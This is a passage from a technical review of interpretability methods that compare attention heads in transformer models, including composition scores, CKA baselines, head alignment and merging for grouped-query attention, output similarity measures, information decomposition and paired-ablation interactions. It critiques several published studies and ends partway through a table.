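One head's weights can also overlap with another's because the first head supplies information to the second. For example, a previous-token head writes information about which token came before each position into the residual stream, and an induction head in a later layer reads it through its keys. The overlap between the first head's output subspace and the second head's key subspace is therefore large, even though the two heads do different things.

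Comparing the same kind of weight in two heads, such as keys with keys, can show whether the heads are similar. To check whether an earlier head feeds a later one, the earlier head's output weights are compared with the later head's query, key or value weights. Two heads in the same layer can be exact copies, but neither can feed the other because the layer adds both outputs at the same time.

Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score to find such connections. If $W_{OV}$ belongs to the earlier head and $B$ is the later head's reading matrix, the score is

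$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{\|W_{OV}B\|}{\|W_{OV}\|\,\|B\|}.$$

Here $B$ is the later head's QK matrix for a connection through queries, the transpose of that matrix for keys, and the later head's OV matrix for values. The head's internal coordinates do not affect the result.

Unlike the projection kernel, the composition score gives more weight to directions that the heads use strongly. For example, suppose an earlier head writes ten times as strongly in direction 1 as in direction 2. If a later head reads ten times as strongly from direction 1 as from an unrelated direction, the composition score is 0.99. If it instead reads ten times as strongly from the unrelated direction as from direction 2, the score is 0.01. The projection kernel is 1 out of 2 in both cases.

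If the residual stream uses all directions equally, the composition score better reflects how much signal passes between the heads. The projection kernel better reflects how many directions they share, but it counts a barely used direction as much as a dominant one.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the 60 strongest connections found by each measure in GPT-2 small, 20 each for queries, keys and values. With the projection kernel, 18 connected two heads of known type, compared with 3 for the composition score. Across all pairs of heads, the two measures gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but their top few per cent largely differed. After a standard simplification that rewrites GPT-2's weights without changing its output, the number of connections between heads of known type fell from 18 to 17 for the projection kernel and from 3 to 0 for the composition score.

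This is good evidence that the projection kernel is less sensitive to arbitrary scaling. It is weaker evidence that the kernel's connections are more often real, because most of the known types come from studies of a single sentence-completion task, and the composition score may detect other relationships.

Heads that are strongly connected are not necessarily similar. For example, one head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (counting from 0) partly attends to its own position, reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that many later heads read from. A search for strong connections therefore finds this head repeatedly, but this does not mean that the model has many copies of it.

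### CKA and its chance level

CKA, the score that Wu and colleagues used to compare whole layers of attention patterns, can also compare weight matrices, though researchers more often apply it to the vectors that a model produces on a text. If $X$ and $Y$ are two heads' weight matrices, each with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, the score is again $\|X^\top Y\|^2$ divided by $\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|$, but without subtracting column means.

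The CKA formula treats rows as samples and columns as features, and it ignores any rotation of the features, so the orientation of a weight matrix matters. If the rows are coordinates of the residual stream and the columns are a head's internal coordinates, CKA ignores rotations of the internal coordinates, as it should. A head and a copy with its internal coordinates rotated by a quarter turn would therefore score as identical, though CKA does not ignore every invertible change of those coordinates.

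If the matrix is transposed, CKA ignores rotations of the residual stream, so two heads that read from completely different directions can receive a perfect score. For example, if each head's 64 value weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, every pair of heads scores exactly 1, whatever the heads read. A 90-degree rotation inside one head may also lower the score between two otherwise identical heads.

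The orientation also determines the score that unrelated matrices receive. Suppose all entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the $p^2$ entries of $X^\top Y$ is a sum of $n$ products, so its expected square is $n$ and the numerator is about $np^2$. In $X^\top X$, the $p$ diagonal entries are close to $n$, while the others have an expected square of $n$. Its squared norm is therefore about $pn^2+p^2n$, and the same holds for $Y^\top Y$. Dividing gives

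$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{np^2}{np(n+p)}=\frac{p}{n+p}.$$

| Model | Samples | Features | Score of random matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 residual-stream coordinates | 64 head coordinates | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 64 head coordinates | 768 residual-stream coordinates | 0.92 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 4,096 residual-stream coordinates | 128 head coordinates | 0.03 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 128 head coordinates | 4,096 residual-stream coordinates | 0.97 |

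Yamagiwa and colleagues also compared heads with CKA, using the head coordinates as samples. The average score between heads in GPT-2 small was 0.81, which does not by itself indicate strong similarity because random matrices are expected to score 0.92. The trained heads probably score lower because they use some of their internal dimensions more than others, which random matrices hardly do.

In the more useful orientation, CKA is closely related to the projection kernel. If the columns of both matrices are perpendicular unit vectors, CKA equals the projection kernel divided by the head's width, so the projection kernel of 7.65 in GPT-2 small would correspond to a CKA of 0.12.

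### Two opposite pictures of LLaMA2-7B

Two studies of LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 32 layers of 32 heads, reached apparently opposite results. *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that the heads' keys and values were almost all close to perpendicular. *DHA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found clusters of heads with very similar key and value weights.

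Jin and colleagues ran the model on 128 sequences of web text, about 262,000 tokens. For each pair of heads in a layer, they computed the cosine between the two heads' value vectors for each token and averaged it over all tokens. They did the same for keys. Most of the averages were near 0.

They then aligned the heads by orthogonal Procrustes analysis, which finds the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings one set of vectors as close as possible to another. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ contain the two heads' values, with one row per token, the method finds the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that minimises

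$$\|V_1-V_2Q\|^2.$$

The singular value decomposition $V_2^\top V_1=\Phi\Sigma\Psi^\top$, where $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal, gives the best match, $Q=\Phi\Psi^\top$. Multiplying the second head's value weights by $Q$ and its output projection by $Q^\top$ leaves the model's output unchanged. For keys, the researchers rotated each pair of coordinates separately, as rotary encoding requires.

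The cosines between heads were much higher after alignment, so the original cosines near 0 were weak evidence of whether the heads were similar. Even heads that compute the same function would have nearly perpendicular value vectors if their internal coordinates were unrelated, because the cosine between two random 128-dimensional vectors is typically within about 0.09 of zero.

Two heads can also have a high cosine after alignment without being duplicates. Suppose each head's value vectors are the sum of a fixed part of length 3 and a token-dependent part of length 1. If the two fixed parts point in different directions, Procrustes alignment can rotate one onto the other, and the cosine will then be about 0.9 even if the token-dependent parts are unrelated. Repeating the alignment with one head's tokens shuffled would show how much of the similarity comes from the fixed parts. Like any comparison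 of values alone, the method also ignores where the heads write, so it cannot distinguish Left from Right, whose values are identical even without alignment.

Chen and colleagues applied CKA directly to the weights. In layer 21 of LLaMA2-7B, counting from 0, the scores between heads' value weights ranged from about 0.9 to 1. They call a layer's average score its redundancy, and conclude that value weights are more redundant than key weights.

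The strength of these scores as evidence depends on which dimension of the matrices the paper treats as samples. Its formulas imply that the samples are the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. Random matrices would then score 0.03. A score above 0.9 would be remarkable, because all 32 heads in the layer would have to read from nearly the same 128 of the 4,096 dimensions, or a few shared directions would have to dominate all their weights.

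But software such as PyTorch stores these matrices the other way round. Applying the formula directly to the stored weights would treat the 128 head coordinates as the samples, and random matrices would then score 0.97. The range reported for layer 21 is close to that value. The paper came without complete code, so it remains uncertain which orientation was used.

How the scores vary with depth is also some reason for suspicion. Chen and colleagues report low redundancy in the first and last layers and high redundancy in the middle. When Yamagiwa and colleagues used head coordinates as samples in GPT-2 small, CKA scores were also low in the early layers and higher from the middle onwards, but the overlap between value subspaces fell with depth. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models.

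Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns in other models and found that middle-layer heads were the least alike, which is almost the reverse. Both findings could be correct, since heads can read similar information from quite different places. But if the CKA scores mostly reflect the shape of the matrices, there may be no conflict to explain.

A projection kernel on the same weights would be more informative, as would CKA reported with its orientation and a random baseline. For heads of this size, the projection kernel between random subspaces is 4, out of a maximum of 128.

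### Merging keys and values

Both studies aimed to convert models to grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory needed for long texts. Head $i$ in group $g$ keeps its own queries and output projection, so its output is

$$c_i=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_{Q,i}\,(XW_{K,g})^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)XW_{V,g}W_{O,i}.$$

A model with 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values stores a quarter as many keys and values as a model with one set per query head. The query heads that share a set can still attend to different tokens and write different outputs. Successful merging therefore shows that the heads can share keys and values, but not that they are interchangeable.

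Shared values also change which weight comparisons are meaningful. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on storing weights with fewer bits, points out that all heads in a group must share the same rotation of their values. Two exact copies within a group would therefore have identical output projections if the shared value matrix has full rank, so comparing the raw output projections would find every exact copy. But comparing key or value subspaces would give a perfect score for any two heads in the group, because they use the same key and value matrices.

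The shared weights are usually the average of the weights of the heads being merged. Averaging can fail even for perfect duplicates if they use different internal coordinates. For example, if one copy has value weights $W_V$ and the other has $-W_V$, with the sign of its output projection reversed to compensate, the value weights average to zero. Aligning the heads first avoids this problem because it gives both copies the same weights.

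Jin and colleagues tested whether alignment helps in practice. They aligned the heads in each group to their average, recalculated the average, and repeated both steps until the results settled. During further training, they gradually replaced each head's original key and value weights with shared weights initialised to the group's average. They also trained the merged model to reproduce the predictions of an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same tasks.

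They compared grouping neighbouring heads, heads with similar keys, and heads with similar values. For the last two, a search repeatedly swapped heads between groups and kept the swaps that increased total similarity within groups. The results below are average accuracies in percent on eight question-answering tests, with alignment based on distances between vectors.

| Key-value heads per layer | Neighbours, not aligned | Neighbours, aligned | Similar keys, aligned | Similar values, aligned |
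|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84.60 | 86.16 | 85.68 | 86.35 |
| 8 | 81.65 | 84.54 | 83.94 | 84.42 |
| 4 | 77.03 | 81.77 | 80.37 | 82.36 |

Alignment improved average accuracy by 1.6 points with 16 key-value heads, 2.9 with 8 and 4.7 with 4. The averages count every question equally, so HellaSwag, which supplies about half the questions, affects them heavily. Weighting all eight tests equally gives the same 2.9-point gain with 8 heads.

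Choosing similar heads mattered much less than aligning them. With 16 key-value heads, grouping by values was 0.2 points better than grouping neighbours. It was 0.1 points worse with 8 and 0.6 points better with 4. Grouping by keys was worse each time. When heads were instead aligned by cosine similarity, grouping by values with 8 key-value heads gave 80.32%, below the result without alignment. The researchers suspect that errors accumulated during the transformation. In a smaller model, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, alignment again helped considerably, and similarity-based grouping made little consistent difference.

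The original model, fine-tuned on the same tasks, scored 85.48%. The merged model with 16 key-value heads scored higher, but it trained for five passes through the data instead of two. The merged model with 8 key-value heads trained for ten. As with shared attention patterns, recovery through training does not show how closely the original heads matched.

### Mixing heads gradually

Chen and colleagues developed decoupled-head attention (DHA), which lets the number of shared key and value heads differ between layers and between keys and values. In their first experiment, they merged four heads of LLaMA2-7B by replacing the key and value weights of head 0 with a weighted mixture of those of heads 0 to 3. They used this mixture for all four query heads and adjusted its proportions over about 400 training steps. The loss stayed almost flat as the share of head 0 fell, and rose only when the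 four shares became nearly equal.

The researchers take this as evidence that similar heads can be fused with little loss of information. The curve supports the practical claim that gradual merging need not damage the model much. It is weaker evidence about similarity, because the researchers did not test mixing four dissimilar heads or removing the heads altogether, and a model with 1,024 heads might tolerate all three changes.

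The full method has three stages. A short search finds which heads are easiest to combine and how many each layer needs. The model then learns how to mix the heads in each group, while a penalty gradually forces all query heads in the group to use the same mixture. The researchers then fix the merged weights and continue ordinary training. Each internal dimension of a head has its own mixing proportions, which allows rescaling but not the rotations of Procrustes alignment. Training must therefore correct any mismatch between the heads' coordinates.

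The search allocated more heads to early layers than to deeper ones. This only partly matches the CKA scores, which suggested that the final layers were less redundant than the middle ones. Because the search accounted for prediction errors, its allocation is probably a better guide to which layers tolerate merging.

Recovering performance after merging took a good deal of training. On nine tests, the original LLaMA2-7B averaged 67.4%. With a quarter of the key-value heads, the DHA version reached 60.7% after a billion tokens of further training, while ordinary grouped-query attention reached 58.0%. After 50 billion tokens, DHA reached 64.8%, 2.6 points below the original. Some of the gap may come from differences between the new training data and Meta's unpublished data.

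The paper's main claim is that DHA retains 97.6% of the original performance using 0.25% of the original training budget, with 75% less memory for keys and values. In the detailed results, however, 97.6% matches the version that keeps half the key-value heads, and so saves only half the memory, after training on 50 billion tokens. That is 2.5% of the 2 trillion tokens used to train LLaMA2.

How the heads were merged mattered less as training continued. Without the gradual mixing stage, the average on seven tests was 5.1 points lower after 0.5 billion tokens and 2.6 points lower after 1 billion. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, lengthening the mixing stage from 0.05 to 0.2 billion tokens raised accuracy right after that stage from 33.7% to 52.5%. After 5 billion tokens of training in total, however, the two versions scored 59.1% and 59.2%.

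Chen and colleagues also tested using CKA to choose which heads to merge. They grouped similar heads in LLaMA2-7B, averaged their weights and trained the model on 5 billion tokens. It scored 60.4%, compared with 60.3% for ordinary grouping and 62.4% for DHA. They attribute the negligible effect of CKA grouping to the fact that similar weights can't necessarily be fused. The size of DHA's advantage is uncertain, because another comparison in the paper gives ordinary grouping 62.1% after the same amount of training.

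This agrees with the results of Jin and colleagues, who used a different measure and also gained little by grouping similar heads. The scores may not reliably predict which heads can share keys and values, or long training may have hidden the benefits of better groups. Testing the merged models before any further training, with random groups as a control, would help distinguish these explanations.

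## Comparing what heads write into the model

Comparing two heads' outputs is a stricter test than comparing their attention patterns, because the output also depends on the OV matrix. Two heads in the same layer are interchangeable on a text if their outputs on it are equal, but equal attention patterns are not enough.

The toy heads Left and Right have the same attention pattern but write different outputs because their output projections differ. On their three-token text, both heads compute the averages 1, 0.89 and 0.8. Left writes (1, 0), (0.89, 0) and (0.8, 0), while Right writes (0, 1), (0, 0.89) and (0, 0.8). Their OV matrices are perpendicular, and their outputs have a cosine similarity of 0 at every position.

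Heads with different attention patterns can also have the same output. Suppose two heads share an OV matrix, and at the last of three tokens one has attention weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the other has (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). To turn one row into the other, 70% of the attention would have to move. But suppose the second and third tokens are the same word, so the heads would write (0, 1) for each of them, and (1, 0) for the first token. Both outputs are then (0.1, 0.9).

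This match depends on the text. If the third token were a different word, for which the heads would write (1, 0), the outputs would be (0.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1), with a cosine similarity of 0.35. Exact matches are also rarer in real models, where two copies of a word usually have different vectors because their positions and contexts differ.

### Before or after the output projection

Some papers use "head output" for the averaged values before the output projection, and others for the vector that reaches the residual stream. This choice can reverse the result of a comparison. Before the projection, Left and Right both have the single value 0.8 at the third position, so they look identical. Conversely, if a head is copied exactly except that its internal coordinates are rotated by 90 degrees, the outputs of the copy and the original have a cosine of 0 before the projection and 1 after it.

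A plain cosine between heads is therefore meaningful only after the projection, where all heads write in the coordinates of the residual stream.

### Cosine and the shared component

The simplest measure takes the cosine between two heads' outputs at each token and averages it over a text. It also gives a rough idea of how well one head could stand in for the other. If one output replaces the other after multiplication by the best possible number, the error, as a share of the original output's length, is

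$$\sqrt{1-\cos^2}.$$

At a cosine of 0.9, the error is 44% as long as the original output, and at 0.99 it is 14%. A real substitution would have a larger error because it would have to use one multiplier for all tokens.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so a token where both heads write almost nothing counts as much as one where they write a lot. Two inactive heads can have a cosine near 0 even though removing either would change very little.

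A large shared component causes the opposite error. Suppose every head writes the same fixed vector $m$ at every token, plus a part $d$ of its own that is perpendicular to $m$ and unrelated to the other heads' parts. The expected cosine between any two heads is

$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2+\|d\|^2}.$$

If $m$ is five times as long as $d$, every pair of heads has a cosine of about 0.96, even though the parts of their outputs that vary with the text are unrelated. Subtracting each head's average output over the text removes $m$ and lowers the cosine to about 0.

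Whether to subtract the average depends on the question. An ablation that replaces a head's output with its average keeps $m$, so the centered comparison is relevant. Setting the output to zero also removes $m$, so the shared component matters.

Centering does not help if the shared component appears at only a few tokens. In a text of 100 tokens, if the outputs at the first token are ten times as long as those at each other token, the first token supplies about half of the total squared length. It can then dominate any measure that pools all tokens, so it is useful to check whether the result changes when that token is left out.

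### Measures that ignore coordinates

SVCCA, which Wu and colleagues used to compare whole layers, can also compare two heads. Each head gets a table with one row per token or text and one column per coordinate of its output. The method then takes four steps:

1. It subtracts each column's average.
2. It applies a singular value decomposition to each table and keeps the main directions, for instance those that account for 99% of the variance.
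3. It finds the combination of one head's directions that correlates most strongly with a combination of the other's, then the next best combination uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This step is canonical correlation analysis.
4. It averages the resulting correlations $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_r$, where $r$ is the smaller number of retained directions.

The score does not depend on the averages, the scale, or any rotation or stretching of the retained directions, so it also does not depend on where in the residual stream a head writes. Left and Right get a perfect score because their outputs rise and fall together.

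SVCCA needs many examples, because with too few, unrelated heads look correlated by chance. With $n$ rows and $p$ retained directions per head, two unrelated heads have an average squared correlation of about $p/(n-1)$, by the same argument as for the overlap between random subspaces. With 400 rows and 100 directions, that average is 0.25, so a typical correlation is around 0.5.

*Representational similarity analysis* builds a table for each head of the similarity or distance between its outputs for every pair of tokens, then correlates the two heads' tables. If the tables hold distances, the result stays the same when a head's outputs are rotated, all scaled by the same factor or shifted by a constant vector. The distances between Left's three outputs are 0.11, 0.2 and 0.09, the same as Right's, so the two heads also get a perfect score with this method.

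*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) builds such tables for single heads. In layer 11 of its model, tokens with similar outputs tended to be close together for every head except one. This tendency could make two heads' tables correlate even if the heads move different information, because a head that spreads its attention widely averages almost the same tokens at neighbouring positions. Comparing only pairs of tokens that are the same distance apart would remove this effect.

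*Vocabulary projection*, often called the logit lens, shows which next tokens a head's output directly promotes. It multiplies the output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vectors into logits. If the first coordinate raises the logit of "tea" and the second raises the logit of "milk", Left promotes "tea" and Right promotes "milk".

This measure distinguishes heads that write to different places, but it misses anything a head writes for later layers to use. A previous-token head, for example, may supply essential information to an induction head without favouring a sensible next word. A tiny difference in the output can also change the top token. The outputs (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) have a cosine similarity of 0.999 but favour different words. Comparing the full probability distributions, for instance by adding the KL divergences in both directions, avoids the second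 problem.

| Measure | What it ignores | Left and Right |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine after the output projection | Length | 0 |
| SVCCA | Average, scale, rotation, stretching | 1 |
| Representational similarity, using distances | Average, overall scale, rotation | 1 |
| Vocabulary projection | Effects that pass through later layers | Different top tokens |

A high SVCCA score and a low cosine are thus compatible. They describe heads that carry related information to different places.

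### High similarity in small vision transformers

In *SHViT*, Yun and Ro (2024) measured how similar the heads of small image models were, to design a faster model. In DeiT-Tiny, which has 12 layers of three heads, the average cosine similarity between heads in the same layer was 78.3% over the last five layers. When they retrained the model with six narrower heads per layer, the average was 64.8%.

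They also removed heads without further training. The table shows four layers of the three-head model, which classified 72.14% of images correctly when intact. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Layer | Average similarity | One head removed | Only one head left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.4% | −1.51 | −4.50 |
| 6 | 47.5% | −0.11 | −0.51 |
| 10 | 76.2% | −0.76 | −1.17 |
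| 12 | 91.2% | −0.26 | −0.54 |

The losses are lower limits, because Yun and Ro report the best result among the possible choices of head. The loss was largest in the layer with the least similar heads, but similarity otherwise predicted the losses poorly. Losing heads did about as much damage in layer 6 as in layer 12, although the heads in layer 6 were only half as similar to each other.

It is also unclear what the similarities measure. The main text describes comparing attention maps, but the formula in the supplement compares averaged values before the output projection. The study seems more likely to have compared attention maps, because nothing in the architecture would make the arbitrary coordinates of different heads line up, and cosines above 90% between averaged values would therefore be surprising. If it did, the similarities show that heads in late layers had similar attention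 patterns, and the removal results show that one head was often enough, but neither result shows that the heads wrote the same thing.

Yun and Ro responded by designing a model whose attention layers each have a single head that processes only part of each vector. The new model's practical success does not show that the old model's heads were copies, and neither does the success of models trained from the start to share attention patterns.

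### Different outputs within a layer of Qwen3-1.7B

A newer study, *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion about the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers wanted to replace most of the model's heads with linear attention, which uses less compute and keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier text. They first asked whether the heads of a layer differ enough to justify treating them separately.

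Tan and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the outputs of the model's 448 heads (28 layers of 16) and found that it varied widely within layers. In most layers, at least one pair of outputs was close to perpendicular. The outputs of whole layers, by contrast, changed smoothly with depth. When they projected each head's output onto the vocabulary, the 16 heads of a middle or late layer had many different top tokens, and the KL divergences between their distributions were large. They conclude that heads within a layer are not redundant copies.

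The evidence supports this for layers as a whole but not for every pair. Sixteen heads form 120 pairs, and a minimum near 0 requires only one dissimilar pair. If 15 heads were identical and the sixteenth were perpendicular to them, the minimum would be 0, but the average would be 0.875. Finding duplicates would require the upper end of the range and each head's closest match.

The cosines may also compare outputs in the wrong space. The paper defines a head's output before the output projection and does not specify whether the cosines use that version. If they do, even two heads that write exactly the same thing into the model would have nearly perpendicular outputs when their internal coordinates are unrelated. The vocabulary results do not have this problem, because the projection onto the vocabulary has to start from the residual stream. They are therefore better evidence, although counting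 top tokens probably exaggerates the differences between heads that write little.

A head can write something distinctive that has almost no direct effect on a given task, so different outputs do not imply that the model needs every head. Tan and colleagues measured heads' direct effects on a task that required retrieving a fact from a long text. They replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt with a different answer, while holding the outputs of later attention layers fixed. Only 29 heads accounted for at least 1% of the difference between the two answers, and 407 accounted for less than 0.5%.

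A further test uses the hybrid models, in which a quarter of the heads kept full attention and the rest were switched to linear attention before further training. The results below are percent accuracies for retrieving one item and for finding the right item among several similar ones, in texts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

| Heads that kept full attention | One item | Among several items |
|---|---|---|
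| Random heads in each layer | 87.1 | 27.7 |
| Most important heads in each layer | 91.1 | 35.1 |
| Random heads from the whole model | 59.4 | 16.6 |
| Most important heads from the whole model | 98.7 | 38.4 |

On shorter texts, choosing the right heads within a layer raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points. On longer texts, it made almost no difference to retrieving a single item (65.2% against 65.3%) and slightly lowered accuracy when retrieving several (16.0% against 17.4%). The choice mattered much more when the number of full-attention heads could vary between layers. The results on shorter texts suggest that heads within a layer differ in ways that matter for retrieval, but further training seems to let other heads in the same layer compensate for much of that difference.

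### Related activity without equal outputs

Heads with different outputs may still respond to the same features of a text. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) mapped these similarities among all the heads of a model. They recorded each head's queries while the model answered 400 reasoning questions and averaged the queries over the tokens of each answer. They then compared heads with a variant of SVCCA and linked the most similar 25% of pairs.

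The variant replaces the average of the canonical correlations with a sum,

$$S=\sum_{q=1}^{r}\operatorname{atanh}(\rho_q),$$

where atanh gives extra weight to correlations close to 1. The researchers explain why they did not use CKA, the similarity score based on comparing examples with one another. Neuroscientists usually link brain regions by the correlation between their activity, and canonical correlation extends this idea from single numbers to vectors. For heads with only one number each, it equals the ordinary correlation without its sign. The researchers present this as the interpretation they wanted for their links, not as evidence that SVCCA is better than CKA in general.

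The sum also depends on how many directions the heads have, so weak correlations across many directions can score higher than strong ones across a few. For example, two heads with 60 correlations of 0.5 score 33, while two with 20 correlations of 0.8 score 22. The method also always links a quarter of the pairs, so the number of links does not measure how many close pairs a model contains.

Among six Qwen and Llama models, those that were better at predicting the correct answers had a stronger "small-world" structure, meaning tight clusters of heads with short routes between them. This structure also strengthened as a Pythia model trained. But ranking the six models by this structure gives almost the same order as ranking them by size, so the result may reflect size more than reasoning ability.

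Huang and colleagues then used the map to decide where to delete individual weights, sparing heads whose links were concentrated in few clusters. When they removed 70% of Qwen3-8B's weights, the full method gave a perplexity of 20.1, compared with 30.1 when they pruned all parts equally. Using the scores only to distribute pruning among heads gave about 40.1, worse than equal pruning. The same pattern appeared with a second pruning method. The map helped pruning only when combined with differences between layers, so these results give little support for using it to find expendable heads.

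Comparing queries does not show whether heads have duplicate outputs. All heads in a layer compute their queries from the same vectors. If those vectors vary mainly along a few directions, and two heads both read these directions, their queries will be strongly correlated even if the heads attend to different tokens and write different outputs.

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear combinations of two to five other heads, called reference heads, can often reconstruct a head's queries, keys and values. With five reference heads, the reconstruction explained on average about 76% of the variance in keys on web text. Storing keys and values only for the reference heads halved the memory required, but it lowered average accuracy by 4.5 to 5.5 percentage points in two models and by more in Llama-3.1-8B. Reconstructing keys reduced accuracy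 much less than reconstructing values.

A head whose output can be predicted from several other heads is not necessarily a copy of any of them. If two heads write perpendicular vectors of equal length and a third writes their sum, the third is perfectly predictable from the other two, but its cosine with each is only 0.71.

### Redundancy and synergy as information

Information theory offers another definition of redundancy. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the activity of two heads, *partial information decomposition* divides what they reveal about a target $Y$ into four parts:

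$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S.$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either source provides on its own. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the information unique to the first and second source, and $S$ is synergistic information, which is available only from both together. If both sources are copies of a coin toss $Y$, they provide one bit of redundant information. If they are separate coin tosses and $Y$ records whether they match, neither source alone reveals anything about $Y$, but together they provide one bit of synergistic information.

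*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to the heads of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and to the experts (alternative feed-forward modules) of DeepSeek V2 Lite. Each model wrote 100-token responses to prompts ranging from grammar correction to creative writing. For every head and token, the researchers recorded the length of the averaged value vector before the output projection.

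For each pair of heads, researchers estimated how much redundant and synergistic information about the pair's future activity persisted from one token to the next. They averaged each value over all of a head's partners, ranked the heads by each average, and subtracted one rank from the other. In every model family tested, heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in early and late layers were mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

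When the researchers then switched off heads, starting with the most synergistic ones changed the next-token predictions more, as measured by KL divergence, than going in random order. They also added random noise to the query and output weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Noise in the most synergistic quarter reduced accuracy most, and noise in the most redundant quarter reduced it least.

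Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues interpret this as the expected result of redundancy, since other heads still carry the information. The experiments show that the ranking predicts how much damage a disturbance causes. They are weaker evidence for the explanation, because the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers and the random controls come from all depths. Damage to middle layers might harm mathematical reasoning for other reasons. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would separate the effect of synergy from that of depth.

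### What the length of an output leaves out

Comparing heads only by the length of their outputs ignores direction, which carries most of the information about what a head writes. Left and Right both have output lengths of 1, 0.89 and 0.8, so this measure treats them as perfect copies even though their outputs are perpendicular. In a real model, two heads that both write little at punctuation could count as redundant while writing different things everywhere else.

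The measure can also miss information entirely. Suppose a head copies the identity of an earlier word and represents each word by a different vector of length 1. Its output carries a lot of information, but the recorded number is always 1. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture the content of a head's output and suggest richer measures.

The estimate of redundancy raises a separate difficulty. The equations of the decomposition do not determine its four parts, so researchers have to add a rule. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that the study used

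$$R=\min\{I(X_1;Y),\,I(X_2;Y)\}.$$

They note that this can be only an upper bound on redundancy, because the rule compares amounts of information without checking whether the content is the same. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent coin tosses and $Y$ records both results, each source provides one bit about $Y$. The rule then gives one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, even though each source supplies a different half of $Y$.

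Tracking information over time removes the false redundancy in such a case but not the false synergy. Suppose the outputs of two heads each stay long or stay short from one token to the next, independently of each other. The equations then give no persistent redundancy and two bits of persistent synergy. So a "synergistic" head may be one whose activity is steady and unrelated to other heads' activity. The heads would not need to combine information, and this would fit the finding by Bali and colleagues that attention patterns are least alike in middle layers.

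Riedl and Rosas also point out that the study covers only pairs of heads. A head could be redundant given three others without being redundant with any one of them. A complete decomposition is impractical for six or more sources.

Describing a head by more than a single number requires much more data. In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) described each head by the sequence of positions it attended to most, a property of its attention pattern rather than its output. Across 500 math problems, nearly all pairs of heads in BERT's first layer had a mutual information of about 6.215, which Bouchaffra interprets as high redundancy. But 6.215 is also the natural logarithm of 500, the highest value that 500 examples can produce. If each head's sequence is different for every problem, any two heads reach this maximum, even if their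 sequences have nothing in common.

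## Removing heads together to find backups

If removing a head changes nothing, the head may be useless on that text, or something else in the model may make up for the loss. Removing heads in pairs or groups helps tell these cases apart.

### What the sign of an interaction means

Let $D(a)$ be the damage from removing head $a$, such as the fall in the margin between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Let $D(a,b)$ be the damage from removing heads $a$ and $b$ together. Their interaction is

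$$I(a,b)=D(a,b)-D(a)-D(b).$$

If either head alone is enough to produce the right answer, removing one does no damage but removing both does, so the interaction is positive. If the heads instead work in sequence, with $a$ finding a piece of information and $b$ passing it on, removing either one stops the information from getting through. Removing the other as well does no further damage, so the interaction is negative.

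| | $D(a)$ | $D(b)$ | $D(a,b)$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both are links in a chain | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each supplies half of the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The last row can describe two exact copies whose outputs add up, so an interaction of zero does not rule out duplicates. The interaction also depends on the measure of damage. If two copies each add 2 to the log-odds of the right answer, removing one lowers the answer's probability from 98% to 88%, and removing both lowers it to 50%. The interaction is then 0 in log-odds but +0.28 in probability.

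The sign reverses if researchers start with both heads missing and add them back. If the heads are redundant, adding either one restores the full benefit and adding both restores no more, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. For any pair, the interaction for adding heads is exactly the negative of the interaction for removing them, so it is easy to expect the wrong sign in a removal experiment.

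### Negative interactions in a jet classifier

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that classifies jets, the narrow sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. The model predicts whether a jet came from a top quark or from a lighter quark or gluon. The researchers picked six important heads from its four main attention layers and zeroed their outputs, one head at a time and in all 15 pairs. They measured damage as the drop in the log-odds that the model assigns to a top quark.

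Several pairs had an interaction of about −1.5 and very similar average outputs. Rai and Ganguly interpret the negative values as redundancy, reasoning that one head partly compensates when the other is missing. The table lists the four same-layer pairs and two pairs from different layers. L0H1 means head 1 of layer 0. The single-head figures follow from the sums the paper reports.

| Pair | Cosine of average outputs | Stronger head removed | Weaker head removed | Both removed | Interaction |
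|---|---|---|---|---|---|
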